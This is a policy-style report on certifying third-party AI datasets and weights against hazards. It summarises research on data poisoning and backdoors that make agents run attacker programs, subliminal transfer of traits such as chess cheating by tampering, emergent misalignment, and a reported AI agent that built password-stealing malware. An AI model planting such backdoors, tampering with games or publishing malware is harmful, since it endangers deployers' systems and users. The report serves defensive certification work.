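A fair comparison would need the number of grafts each bank distributed, by type, and active follow-up of the patients who received them. It would also have to account for the possibility that careful banks are more likely to seek accreditation. An AI certifier could plan for such a comparison from the start by collecting incident reports on both certified and uncertified datasets and recording how widely deployers used each one.

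## What can be wrong with a dataset or checkpoint from an outside supplier?

There appears to be no agreed list of hazards for training data and weights, but one can be drafted from the FDA's three conditions for listing an infection: risk of transmission, severity, and an available screen or test.

The first condition applies well to AI because the eCFR wording covers deliberate release and risks to people who handle the material. Deliberate contamination is one of the main worries about training data, and some model files harm whoever opens them.

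The second condition is severity, which the regulation defines in medical terms. In this report, a defect is severe if it could cause the finished system, or the file itself, to seriously harm people, property or computers.

### Poisoned training data

Anyone who can edit a public web page can try to poison a dataset scraped from the web. Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

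The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, the amount usually considered efficient. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

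At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The planted behaviour was narrow. The model produced gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and otherwise wrote normally. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In another of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

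Still, the result is a reason for certifiers to limit contamination by absolute count rather than by percentage. Even a limit of 0.001% would allow about 1,500 such documents into the largest model's training data, six times the number that worked.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and did include post-training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then post-trained each model on only clean data to make it an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

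The largest model did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger could occur in an ordinary request. The rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. The largest model's rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

The 92.7% success rate counts any success within 32 tries, so the attack is less reliable on a single try than that figure suggests. If all prompts were equally susceptible and each try were independent, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce the same result. But an agent with many users would give an attacker far more than 32 tries.

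The attack also used much more poisoned data than the 2025 study, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000. When Hu and colleagues tried about 500,000 tokens, the attack still worked some of the time. So 250 documents may be enough to plant some unwanted behavior, but nobody has shown that they can make an agent reliably dangerous.

A buyer who checks only quality would not notice the poisoning. Without the trigger, the poisoned models ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries, and after the first stage of training, their average scores on ability tests were within a point of the clean models' scores.

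### Backdoors in supplied weights

A supplier of weights may plant a backdoor or unknowingly pass one on from poisoned data. Many deployers fine-tune a downloaded checkpoint on their own clean data and might hope that this removes any backdoor.

Backdoors can survive attempts to remove or disrupt them. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a robot-control model in which 1% poisoned data created a backdoor that redirected the robot's movements. The backdoor kept 84% to 90% of its original success rate after up to 5,000 further steps of clean training, or when the camera images were blurred or compressed. The robot also became slightly worse at its normal tasks, so some of the drop in the backdoor's success rate probably came from general damage rather than removal of the backdoor. In the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, the backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training.

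These are laboratory demonstrations on fairly small models, and the German-switching backdoor faded with clean training. A deployer therefore can't assume that a backdoor will persist or that fine-tuning will remove it. Asking about lineage can identify a risky supplier, but an honest supplier whose web data was poisoned would have nothing suspicious to report.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

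Model-generated data can carry a trait of the model that wrote it even when the text has nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. They told one model to love owls and had it write number sequences. A second model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too.

The transfer depends on which models are involved. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it worked when teacher and student descended from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model.

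Dubiński and colleagues tested traits more worrying than a harmless love of owls. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. Another teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

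These figures probably overstate the risk from purchased text. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which a buyer of ordinary text files doesn't receive. But text alone did pass on a skill. A teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters.

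Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap and common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r sets how complex the correction BA can be, and α sets its strength. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training updated all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the prompt began with the same standing instruction as in training, and in 12.9% without it.

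The two papers are compatible, because Dubiński and colleagues also trained all their student models with LoRA. This hazard looks minor for a developer that trains all of a model's weights. It matters more to a deployer that uses LoRA to fine-tune an open model on text generated by a related model.

The simplest screen is to ask the supplier which model wrote the data and what that model's base model was. Researchers are also developing technical checks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work that traced most of the transfer to a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different choices. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer. The paper also introduces a way to read an acquired trait from the changes in the student's weights, though only after training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents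 a method that finds and blocks the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

### Bad examples that spoil general behaviour

A dataset can also do damage without an attacker or a trigger. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment.

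Emergent misalignment takes many more bad examples than poisoning does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, some right and some wrong. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong (1,500 examples) or 75% of the code was insecure (4,500 examples). A careless contractor could plausibly supply that many. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones, so a quick read-through might miss the worst data.

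Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trace the effect to "personas" that a model learns in its original training and that bad examples strengthen. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of similar patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Banning such material from web data would mean banning much of fiction, so it makes more sense for a certifier to check the fine-tuning examples.

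Susceptibility varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. They score each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If 20% of a model's answers are deceptive before training and 60% are after, the score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079.

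The last two were the newest models tested, which is encouraging, but Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.425 on deception. Qwen3.8 may have resisted the training method more than the data, because LoRA reaches only part of its unusual architecture. Ministral's score, the highest, may also be inflated, because the model lost some of its general ability in training.

Emergent misalignment is easier to deal with than a backdoor. In the OpenAI experiments, training on about 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a screen in which a language model judges, before training, whether a dataset is likely to cause it and flags the rows that would contribute.

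### Malicious code in model files

Some model files contain programs that run when someone loads or uses the model and harm the computer, regardless of how the model was trained. This is similar to the risk to staff who handle tissue, because a model can infect a company's computers even if the company only meant to try it out.

This hazard has the clearest record of real incidents. Several happened in 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models:

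- In March, a file posing as Qwen2, an open model, gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), it had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it.
- From September, attackers published 31 malicious repositories that also posed as Qwen2. They had more than 32,000 downloads, and the site's automatic checks missed the most popular one, as Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported from research by the firm Pluto Security. Some of the files secretly used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency.
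- In November, an AI agent published models that stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) says that the site disabled all 13 repositories the same day and that investigators found no real victims.

Download counts overstate the number of victims, because one person can download a file many times and never run it.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. They had 2,428 downloads, and Hugging Face then blocked all five, according to Dobler (2026), in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*. One repository in 650,000 is a low rate, but it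 is a minimum for malicious models in general, because it covers only one format and only models still online on the day of the scan.

A tool released with the scan can rebuild an infected GGUF file without the malicious parts and leave the weights unchanged. Tissue banks have no equally good way to disinfect bone, since high doses of radiation weaken it.

### False claims of origin

Most of the fake Qwen2 downloads came from a repository that contained no model. In May 2026 another impostor copied OpenAI's release of a privacy tool, including almost all of its documentation, and added a program that stole data from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported over 200,000 downloads of the copy, though the attackers probably inflated the count.

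An impostor can take over a real developer's abandoned account name instead of using a lookalike. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described this as "model namespace reuse". Software that fetches a model by name may then download the impostor's files.

A false claim about where a dataset or model came from is dangerous because it defeats other checks. For example, a supplier that passes off chatbot output as human writing also hides the information needed to screen for subliminal learning. The false donor records at Biomedical Tissue Services similarly hid information needed to screen donors. A false origin doesn't itself make a model misbehave, and a mislabelled copy of a good model works as well as the original.

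### Leaked test questions

A dataset may contain questions and answers from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for measuring what a model can do or how safely it behaves. These often end up on public web pages, where scrapers collect them. A supplier could also add them deliberately to make its data look more effective. A model trained on them may then score well from memory.

Leakage makes a test look clean without making the product safer, just as leftover antibiotic does in a tissue culture. Leakage affects safety research too. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that their eight models may have seen some of the evaluation questions in earlier training.

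A certifier with access to the data can search it for known questions, though a search for exact wording would miss paraphrases and translations. If only the weights are available, the certifier can test the model on new, unpublished questions. In a similar experiment, Dubiński and colleagues asked models to predict the output of a small, randomly generated network that couldn't have been in anyone's training data.

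### Unlawful or unconsented content

A dataset may contain private medical details, books copied without a licence or illegal images. Scrapers gather such material along with everything else, as happened with LAION-5B, an image dataset that its makers withdrew in 2023. A model can memorise some of its training data and reproduce it later.

These defects differ from the others because they concern rights. A model trained on pirated novels may work perfectly and be safe for its users, but it harms authors who took no part in the deal. Illegal images of children are far more serious, but their main victims are also the people shown rather than the deployer.

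Testing can't settle most of these cases. Software can find identity numbers or match known illegal images, but only a licence or a record of consent can show whether the author of a passage agreed to its use.

Tissue regulation offers little help with rights to the data. Part 1271 has no rule on donor or family consent to donation, which state law governs. If a dataset certificate covers rights, it should state them separately from safety, so that a deployer doesn't assume a licensed dataset is safe.

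### Attackers who adapt

Attackers on AI systems can study the screening and quickly change their methods to pass it, whereas a virus can evolve but can't deliberately adapt to a donor questionnaire. When Hugging Face removed the first wave of fake Qwen2 models, 19 more repositories appeared within days. The AI agent that published password-stealing models released a new version five hours after its first attempt, and the new version drew no warning.

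This affects how much a certifier should publish. The FDA can publish its criteria without making a hepatitis test less effective. If a certifier published exactly how its filter works, it would help attackers get past it, but suppliers need to know what they have to check. The certifier could publish the list of hazards and what suppliers must do about them, and keep some of its tests secret.

### Applying the three conditions

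No agency appears to license tests for datasets or weights, so for now every AI hazard would have to meet the third condition through screening, as tuberculosis does in the FDA's draft guidance. The last column gives a suggested decision for each hazard.

| Hazard | Can it be passed on? | Is it severe? | Is there a screen or test? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes, with as few as 250 documents for a simple behaviour | Yes, if it makes an agent run an attacker's program | Partly: source checks and filters | List |
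| Backdoor in weights | Yes, and it can survive fine-tuning | Yes, depending on the planted behaviour | Weak: lineage questions, with no dependable test for an unknown trigger | List provisionally, and state the gap on the certificate |
| Traits in model-generated data | Yes, mainly with a shared base model and LoRA | Possibly: cheating has passed on in the laboratory | Yes: ask which model wrote the data | List for data from related models |
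| Emergent misalignment | Yes, if a large share of the examples is bad | Yes, though clean examples can reverse it | Yes: review the examples before training | List |
| Malicious code in files | Yes, to whoever loads or runs the model | Yes, for computers and the data on them | Yes, but scanners have missed real cases | List |
| False origin | Yes, the false label travels with the file | Only indirectly, by defeating other checks | Yes: compare the file with the developer's original | Cover in the rules on records |
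| Leaked test questions | Yes | Only indirectly, by making test scores unreliable | Partly: text searches and unpublished questions | Cover in the rules on testing |
| Unlawful or unconsented content | Yes, if the model memorises it | Sometimes, mostly for people outside the deal | Partly: image matching, licences and consent records | Put on a separate list for rights |

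## Can a supplier's account of where data and weights came from be checked?

Several of the screens in the table above depend on what a supplier says about its own product. Tissue banks also rely on other people's answers, but a donor's relatives rarely profit from giving a wrong one. A supplier may lose a sale by admitting a problem, and the recovery firm that falsified donor records had a similar motive.

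A certifier could accept written statements, which are easy to produce and easy to fake. It could ask for digital signatures, which expose any later change to a file. It could also look for evidence of the training by re-running part of it or comparing the finished weights with those of other models.

### Written statements

| Document | Subject | Contents | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Why and how someone collected it, what it contains, how to use it | Mostly prose |
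| Model card | A model | Purpose, training data, test results, limitations | Mostly prose |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | A dataset | Source, provenance and permitted use | Standard fields |
| AI bill of materials | A model and its parts | Base model, datasets, licences, software | Machine-readable list |

The Data & Trust Alliance is a group of large companies that agreed on common fields for describing data. A bill of materials lists ingredients, usually in SPDX or CycloneDX, two formats software companies already use. The supplier provides the answers in all four documents, and nobody else has to check them.

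Licences are the best-studied part of these records. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. With help from legal experts, they looked for the licence each dataset's creators had given it. They then compared their findings with the labels on three websites where developers find data. The last two rows of this table come from their published counts.

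| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence shown | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Label too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Datasets labelled for commercial use | 519 | 462 | 351 |
| Of those, actually limited to non-commercial or academic use | 58 (11%) | 122 (26%) | 7 (2%) |

The reviewers found licences for 894 of the 1,289 datasets that had no licence label on Hugging Face. The "too permissive" row is harder to interpret because it counts restricted datasets with no label as errors. The last row excludes those cases, and it still means that about one in four "commercial" labels on Hugging Face was wrong in a way that could get a company sued.

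That share may be somewhat too high, because the reviewers treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Whether those terms bind someone who only downloads the data is disputed. Most of the wrong labels were honest mistakes in which a contributor assumed that the licence for a project's code also covered its data.

To check the records, volunteers went through about 500 academic papers looking for the original sources of the text, but 7% of the datasets still traced back to unidentified web pages.

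Records also get lost when data and models change hands. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) followed 124,278 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. Among datasets whose labels allowed free reuse, 96.5% lacked the full licence text that such licences require. Only 28% of models trained on datasets with both the text and a copyright notice kept the notice, and only 6% of applications kept the notice of a properly documented model. A tissue bank, by contrast, must send a summary of the donor's records with every graft.

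### Models with no named parent

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the base model they started from, but it doesn't require or verify this. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang et al., 2026) examined all 2,751,212 models on the site in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% named one. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% did not. Few of the models without a named base can be originals, since the paper classes 99.6% of all models as fine-tunes.

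A named parent model may also be wrong. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy these details from other people's models or edit them in ways that break the true lineage. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), however, reports that where a model named its parent in both its configuration file and its description page, the two agreed. But the same uploader controls both files, so their agreement does not independently confirm the parent.

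In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a standard tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each to generate bills of materials from what suppliers had published. The average bill scored 54.3 out of 100 for completeness. Only 39% listed any dataset, and 73% listed a licence. Nearly every bill had text in the description field, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) were meaningful.

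The tool probably caused some of these gaps. It found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because model cards are supposed to contain one. The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, so a bill with the wrong base model would score as well as a correct one.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Under the common SHA-256 formula, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes that to ef537f25. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a certificate that gives the hash identifies one exact file. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash because it comes from the contents, unlike the barcode on the box in the Colorado tuberculosis case.

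The supplier signs a file with a private key, a secret number that only it should have. Software combines the key with the file's hash to make the signature. The supplier also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature but not to make a new one.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a specification and a tool for signing models. The process works like this:

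1. The supplier's software hashes every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. The supplier signs the manifest and publishes it with the model.
4. The deployer hashes the files it has downloaded and compares them with the manifest.
5. The deployer checks the signature, and checks that the signer is the supplier it meant to use.

Suppliers who don't want to look after a long-lived signing key can use Sigstore, a free service. They log in with an ordinary account. Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes, then it records the signature in a public log.

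Suppose a supplier sells a file of 10,000 answers to medical questions and signs both the file and a statement that doctors wrote the answers.

| What happened | Does the supplier's signature check out? | What the buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors wrote the answers | Yes | The supplier signed this exact file and statement |
| A chatbot wrote the answers and the supplier lied | Yes | The same |
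| The supplier unknowingly included poisoned answers | Yes | The same |
| Someone changed one answer after signing | No | The file is not the one the supplier signed |
| An impostor signed a different file with its own key | No | The file did not come from the supplier |
| A thief stole the supplier's key and signed a different file | Yes | The same as in the first row, but wrongly |

Signatures are therefore a good defence against false claims of origin, but only for people who check them. Downloaders who insisted on a signature from Alibaba, which develops Qwen, would have rejected the fake Qwen2 models on Hugging Face. A signature doesn't stop a supplier from lying, but it makes the lie easier to prove later, because the supplier can't plausibly deny having made the statement.

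Many people convert a model to another format or compress it to run on a smaller computer, and either step changes the hashes of its files. A certificate tied to the original files would no longer cover the new version, even if the two behaved almost identically. Whoever changed the model would have to sign a new record linking the old and new hashes, as a tissue bank must do when it gives a graft a new code.

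### Attestations from the training platform

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file. For a model, it could state that a training script with hash A, a base checkpoint with hash B and a dataset with hash C produced weights with hash D. A deployer could then look up whether the dataset had a certificate.

The value of an attestation depends on who signs it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, sorts software by how hard its build record would be to forge:

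- Level 1. A record exists, but the supplier may have written it and need not have signed it.
- Level 2. A hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- Level 3. The service also isolates each job and keeps its signing key out of reach of the people running the job.

SLSA was written for ordinary software, but a cloud company that runs training jobs could issue the same kind of record. At level 3, a supplier trying to hide its base model would have to break into the cloud service or train elsewhere. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a research tool that produces a signed bill of materials in this way during training.

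An attestation covers one training job, so if a model is the third in a chain of fine-tunes, a deployer needs an attestation from each stage. The deployer can trace the model back only until they reach a supplier that didn't provide one. Three quarters of Hugging Face models are listed without a parent model, so most models could currently be traced back only a very short way.

Some processors can sign the record themselves. They run a job in a protected area that the computer's owner can't alter, hash the inputs and outputs, and sign the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Erfan and colleagues mention several research systems that do this for machine learning. One of them, AICert, links the training settings, the dataset hashes and the resulting model in one proof. Checking the proof takes little more work than checking a signature, but the deployer has to trust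 the chip's manufacturer and the security of the protected area.

### Re-running parts of the training

A supplier without attested hardware can save evidence as it trains. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a protocol for this called proof-of-learning. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, explains how it would work:

1. At regular intervals, the supplier saves the current weights, a list of the data it used since the last save, and the state of the training algorithm.
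2. The verifier picks an interval, loads the weights from its start and trains on the listed data.
3. The verifier compares the result with the weights the supplier saved at the end of the interval, and rejects the proof if they differ too much.

Checking every interval would mean repeating the whole training run, so the verifier checks a sample. If the supplier faked a share *f* of the intervals and the verifier picks *m* at random, the chance of catching at least one is

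P = 1 − (1 − f)^m

Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the supplier faked ten of them. Re-running 50 intervals would catch the supplier about 39% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require re-running about 300, or nearly a third of the original training. Poisoning is even harder to catch this way because a supplier could fit 250 poisoned documents into a single interval, and re-running 50 would include that interval only 5% of the time.

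Storage is another cost. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 15 gigabytes, so 1,000 saved copies would need about 15 terabytes, and saving the state of the training algorithm would take more. Suppliers may also refuse, for commercial reasons, to show anyone their data and unfinished weights.

The protocol has a more basic weakness in its third step. Repeating the same training on different hardware gives slightly different weights, so the verifier has to accept small differences, which a cheat can exploit. In 2022 researchers showed how to build a false sequence of checkpoints that passed the check and took much less computation than real training. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) argues that the protocol is less secure than people had assumed.

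*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tries to close these gaps. It uses "proof-of-training-data" for any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights, and it adds two checks. First, the supplier must commit in advance to the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, so it can't pick a convenient one afterwards. Second, because a model temporarily fits data it has just been trained on unusually well, the verifier looks for this effect in the saved checkpoints. If a listed document shows no such effect, the supplier probably didn't train on it.

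In experiments, the new checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. But the second check works best against a supplier that lists data it didn't use. A supplier hiding poisoned documents would leave them off the list, and the verifier can't look for traces of documents it doesn't have. If the supplier lists poisoned documents without knowing they are poisoned, the proof is still valid.

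Cryptographers are working on checks that use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a supplier prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data that went into it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies these proofs to fine-tuning and ties them to a record of the data's provenance. With ZkAudit, the supplier commits to its data and weights, and an auditor can then request any calculation on them, such as a search for known poisoned text. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, involves chance, and builds each step on the last.

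These proofs still take too much computation for large models. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes earlier methods as computationally demanding or limited to very small designs, and proposes verifying random samples of the training instead. It also aims to prove that a supplier did not use a particular piece of data, which would be very useful to a certifier with a list of known bad files. *OVIG* (2026) and *SciCheck* (2026) also attempt to verify training. None of these methods seems ready yet to be a condition of certification for a large model.

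### Testing whether one model descends from another

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) points out that a model inherits its ancestors' training data, so a supplier that hides a model's parent also hides training data. Outsiders can check lineage more easily than any other part of a supplier's account, and they don't need the supplier's records to do it.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only a model's answers. It sends the same *T* short random prompts to the suspect and to a possible parent, and counts how often both give the same next token:

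μ = (number of matching answers) / T

Unrelated models also agree often, so the test repeats the comparison with control models known not to be ancestors. It indicates descent only if the possible parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does. Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 1,800 of 3,000 prompts (60%) and the closest control on 1,350 (45%). That gap is more than 11 standard errors, which is far too large to be due to chance.

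A resemblance between two models could still have another explanation, such as similar training data. In the study, sending more prompts identified more true descendants but also produced more false positives, because the test began to pick up resemblances unrelated to descent. The choice of controls also matters a great deal. With only four randomly chosen controls, more than 90% of the positive results in one set of models were wrong.

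*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger test for anyone who has the weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small components called hidden units. Their order depends on the random numbers that training started from, and fine-tuning doesn't change it. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs come in the same order. Two unrelated models with ten units each would have the same order by chance about once in 3.6 million comparisons, and a layer of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version has 11,008 units.

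A dishonest supplier could shuffle the units without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that pairs the units in two different ways and checks whether the pairings agree, which they should even after a shuffle. The test still recognised a descendant after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Its error rate was estimated from experiments, whereas the first test's follows from a mathematical proof.

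*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) turns several published methods into a free tool. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the full 15 gigabytes, compares the sample with 37 well-known base models, and takes about two minutes on a laptop.

| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Bin Adil and Aamir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Answers only | All the weights | A sample of the weights |
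| Models tested | More than 600, up to 4 billion parameters | 21 in the main experiment, all with the same design | 15, from 6 families |
| True descendants found | 80–90% | All 69 related pairs | 13 of 13, with two special cases left out |
| False accusations | 5–10% of all accusations | As rare as the user chooses, given honest training | 0 of 107 unrelated pairs |
| Main way to evade it | Heavy retraining or altered answers | Shuffled units, for the first test | Large-scale retraining |

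The last column doesn't rule out a meaningful false-match rate. A tool that falsely matched 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 5% chance of passing 107 comparisons without an error, and would produce about one false match on average when checking a new model against all 37 bases. The real rate is probably much lower, since the unrelated pairs scored well below the tool's threshold, but a certifier would want a larger trial before refusing a certificate based on the tool's result alone.

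The tool can also work out the proportions of a merged model, which is made by averaging the weights of several parent models. The makers of Monarch-7B published its proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. From samples of the weights, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It needs a list of possible parents, and if the true parent isn't on the list, the proportions are misleading. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method for models with several ancestors. The method returns a set of models that includes all the true ancestors, at a confidence level the user chooses.

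A neutral body that ran these tests routinely would be useful in disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. On one measure, the two models had a correlation of 0.927, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, and the analysis disappeared from the web. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

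None of the tests that compare weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's output. The new model can learn from that output without sharing any of the other model's weights. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) covers allegations that two Chinese companies distilled an OpenAI model, and comparing weights couldn't settle them. This limitation is less serious for subliminal learning, because hidden traits pass mainly between models with a common base. A lineage test can find a common base if the certifier has access to the model that generated the data.

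### The hidden base of Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi, a family of open models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor to explain. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 starting from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that the use was part of an authorised commercial partnership.

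Cursor had permission but hadn't told its customers, who found out from leftover references that Cursor could easily have removed. A signature would not have exposed the omission, because Cursor could have validly signed Composer 2 without naming its parent model. Customers also had no weights to compare, so they could only run tests based on the model's answers.

Composer 2 would have been difficult for those tests. A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as Kimi's. The most heavily retrained model that Zhu and colleagues highlight had extra training equal to only 37.5% of the original, and they could examine its weights.

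An attestation would have worked better. According to Moonshot's post, Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models and training. Fireworks could have signed a record that listed the hash of Kimi K2.5 among the inputs, and a certifier could have required such a record.

Disclosure doesn't seem to deter customers. In August 2026 the legal technology company Harvey named Kimi K3 as the base of its new model on the day it announced the model, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026). Cursor has become more open too. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor published the training recipe for Composer 2 and followed it again for Composer 2.5. It lists the data that Cursor added as undisclosed, so a certifier could record Composer 2.5's base model but not what Cursor trained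 it on afterwards.

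## Can tests find contamination before deployment?

A supplier can document every source honestly and still pass on poisoned text that nobody noticed. A certifier would therefore want to test the data and weights themselves, as a tissue bank tests a donor's blood. Two figures describe such a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of contaminated items the test flags. Specificity is the share of clean items it passes, so a test with 95% specificity has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

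Malware scanners already look for malicious code in model files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats backdoors as a separate, subtler problem, because a backdoor is a behaviour stored in the weights, with no malicious code for a scanner to find.

### Filtering the data

Developers routinely filter web text before training. A typical pipeline extracts the main text of each page, identifies its language, applies rules about the text's form and removes near-duplicates. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed faulty text and code to web crawlers. They found made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. Yet 93.6% of its code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

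They also tested the output of "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Only 16.4% of that text passed the filters at first, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the figure to 91.9%. The filters check the form of the text but not whether its content is correct. Common Crawl already contains 564 distinct documents from three such sites.

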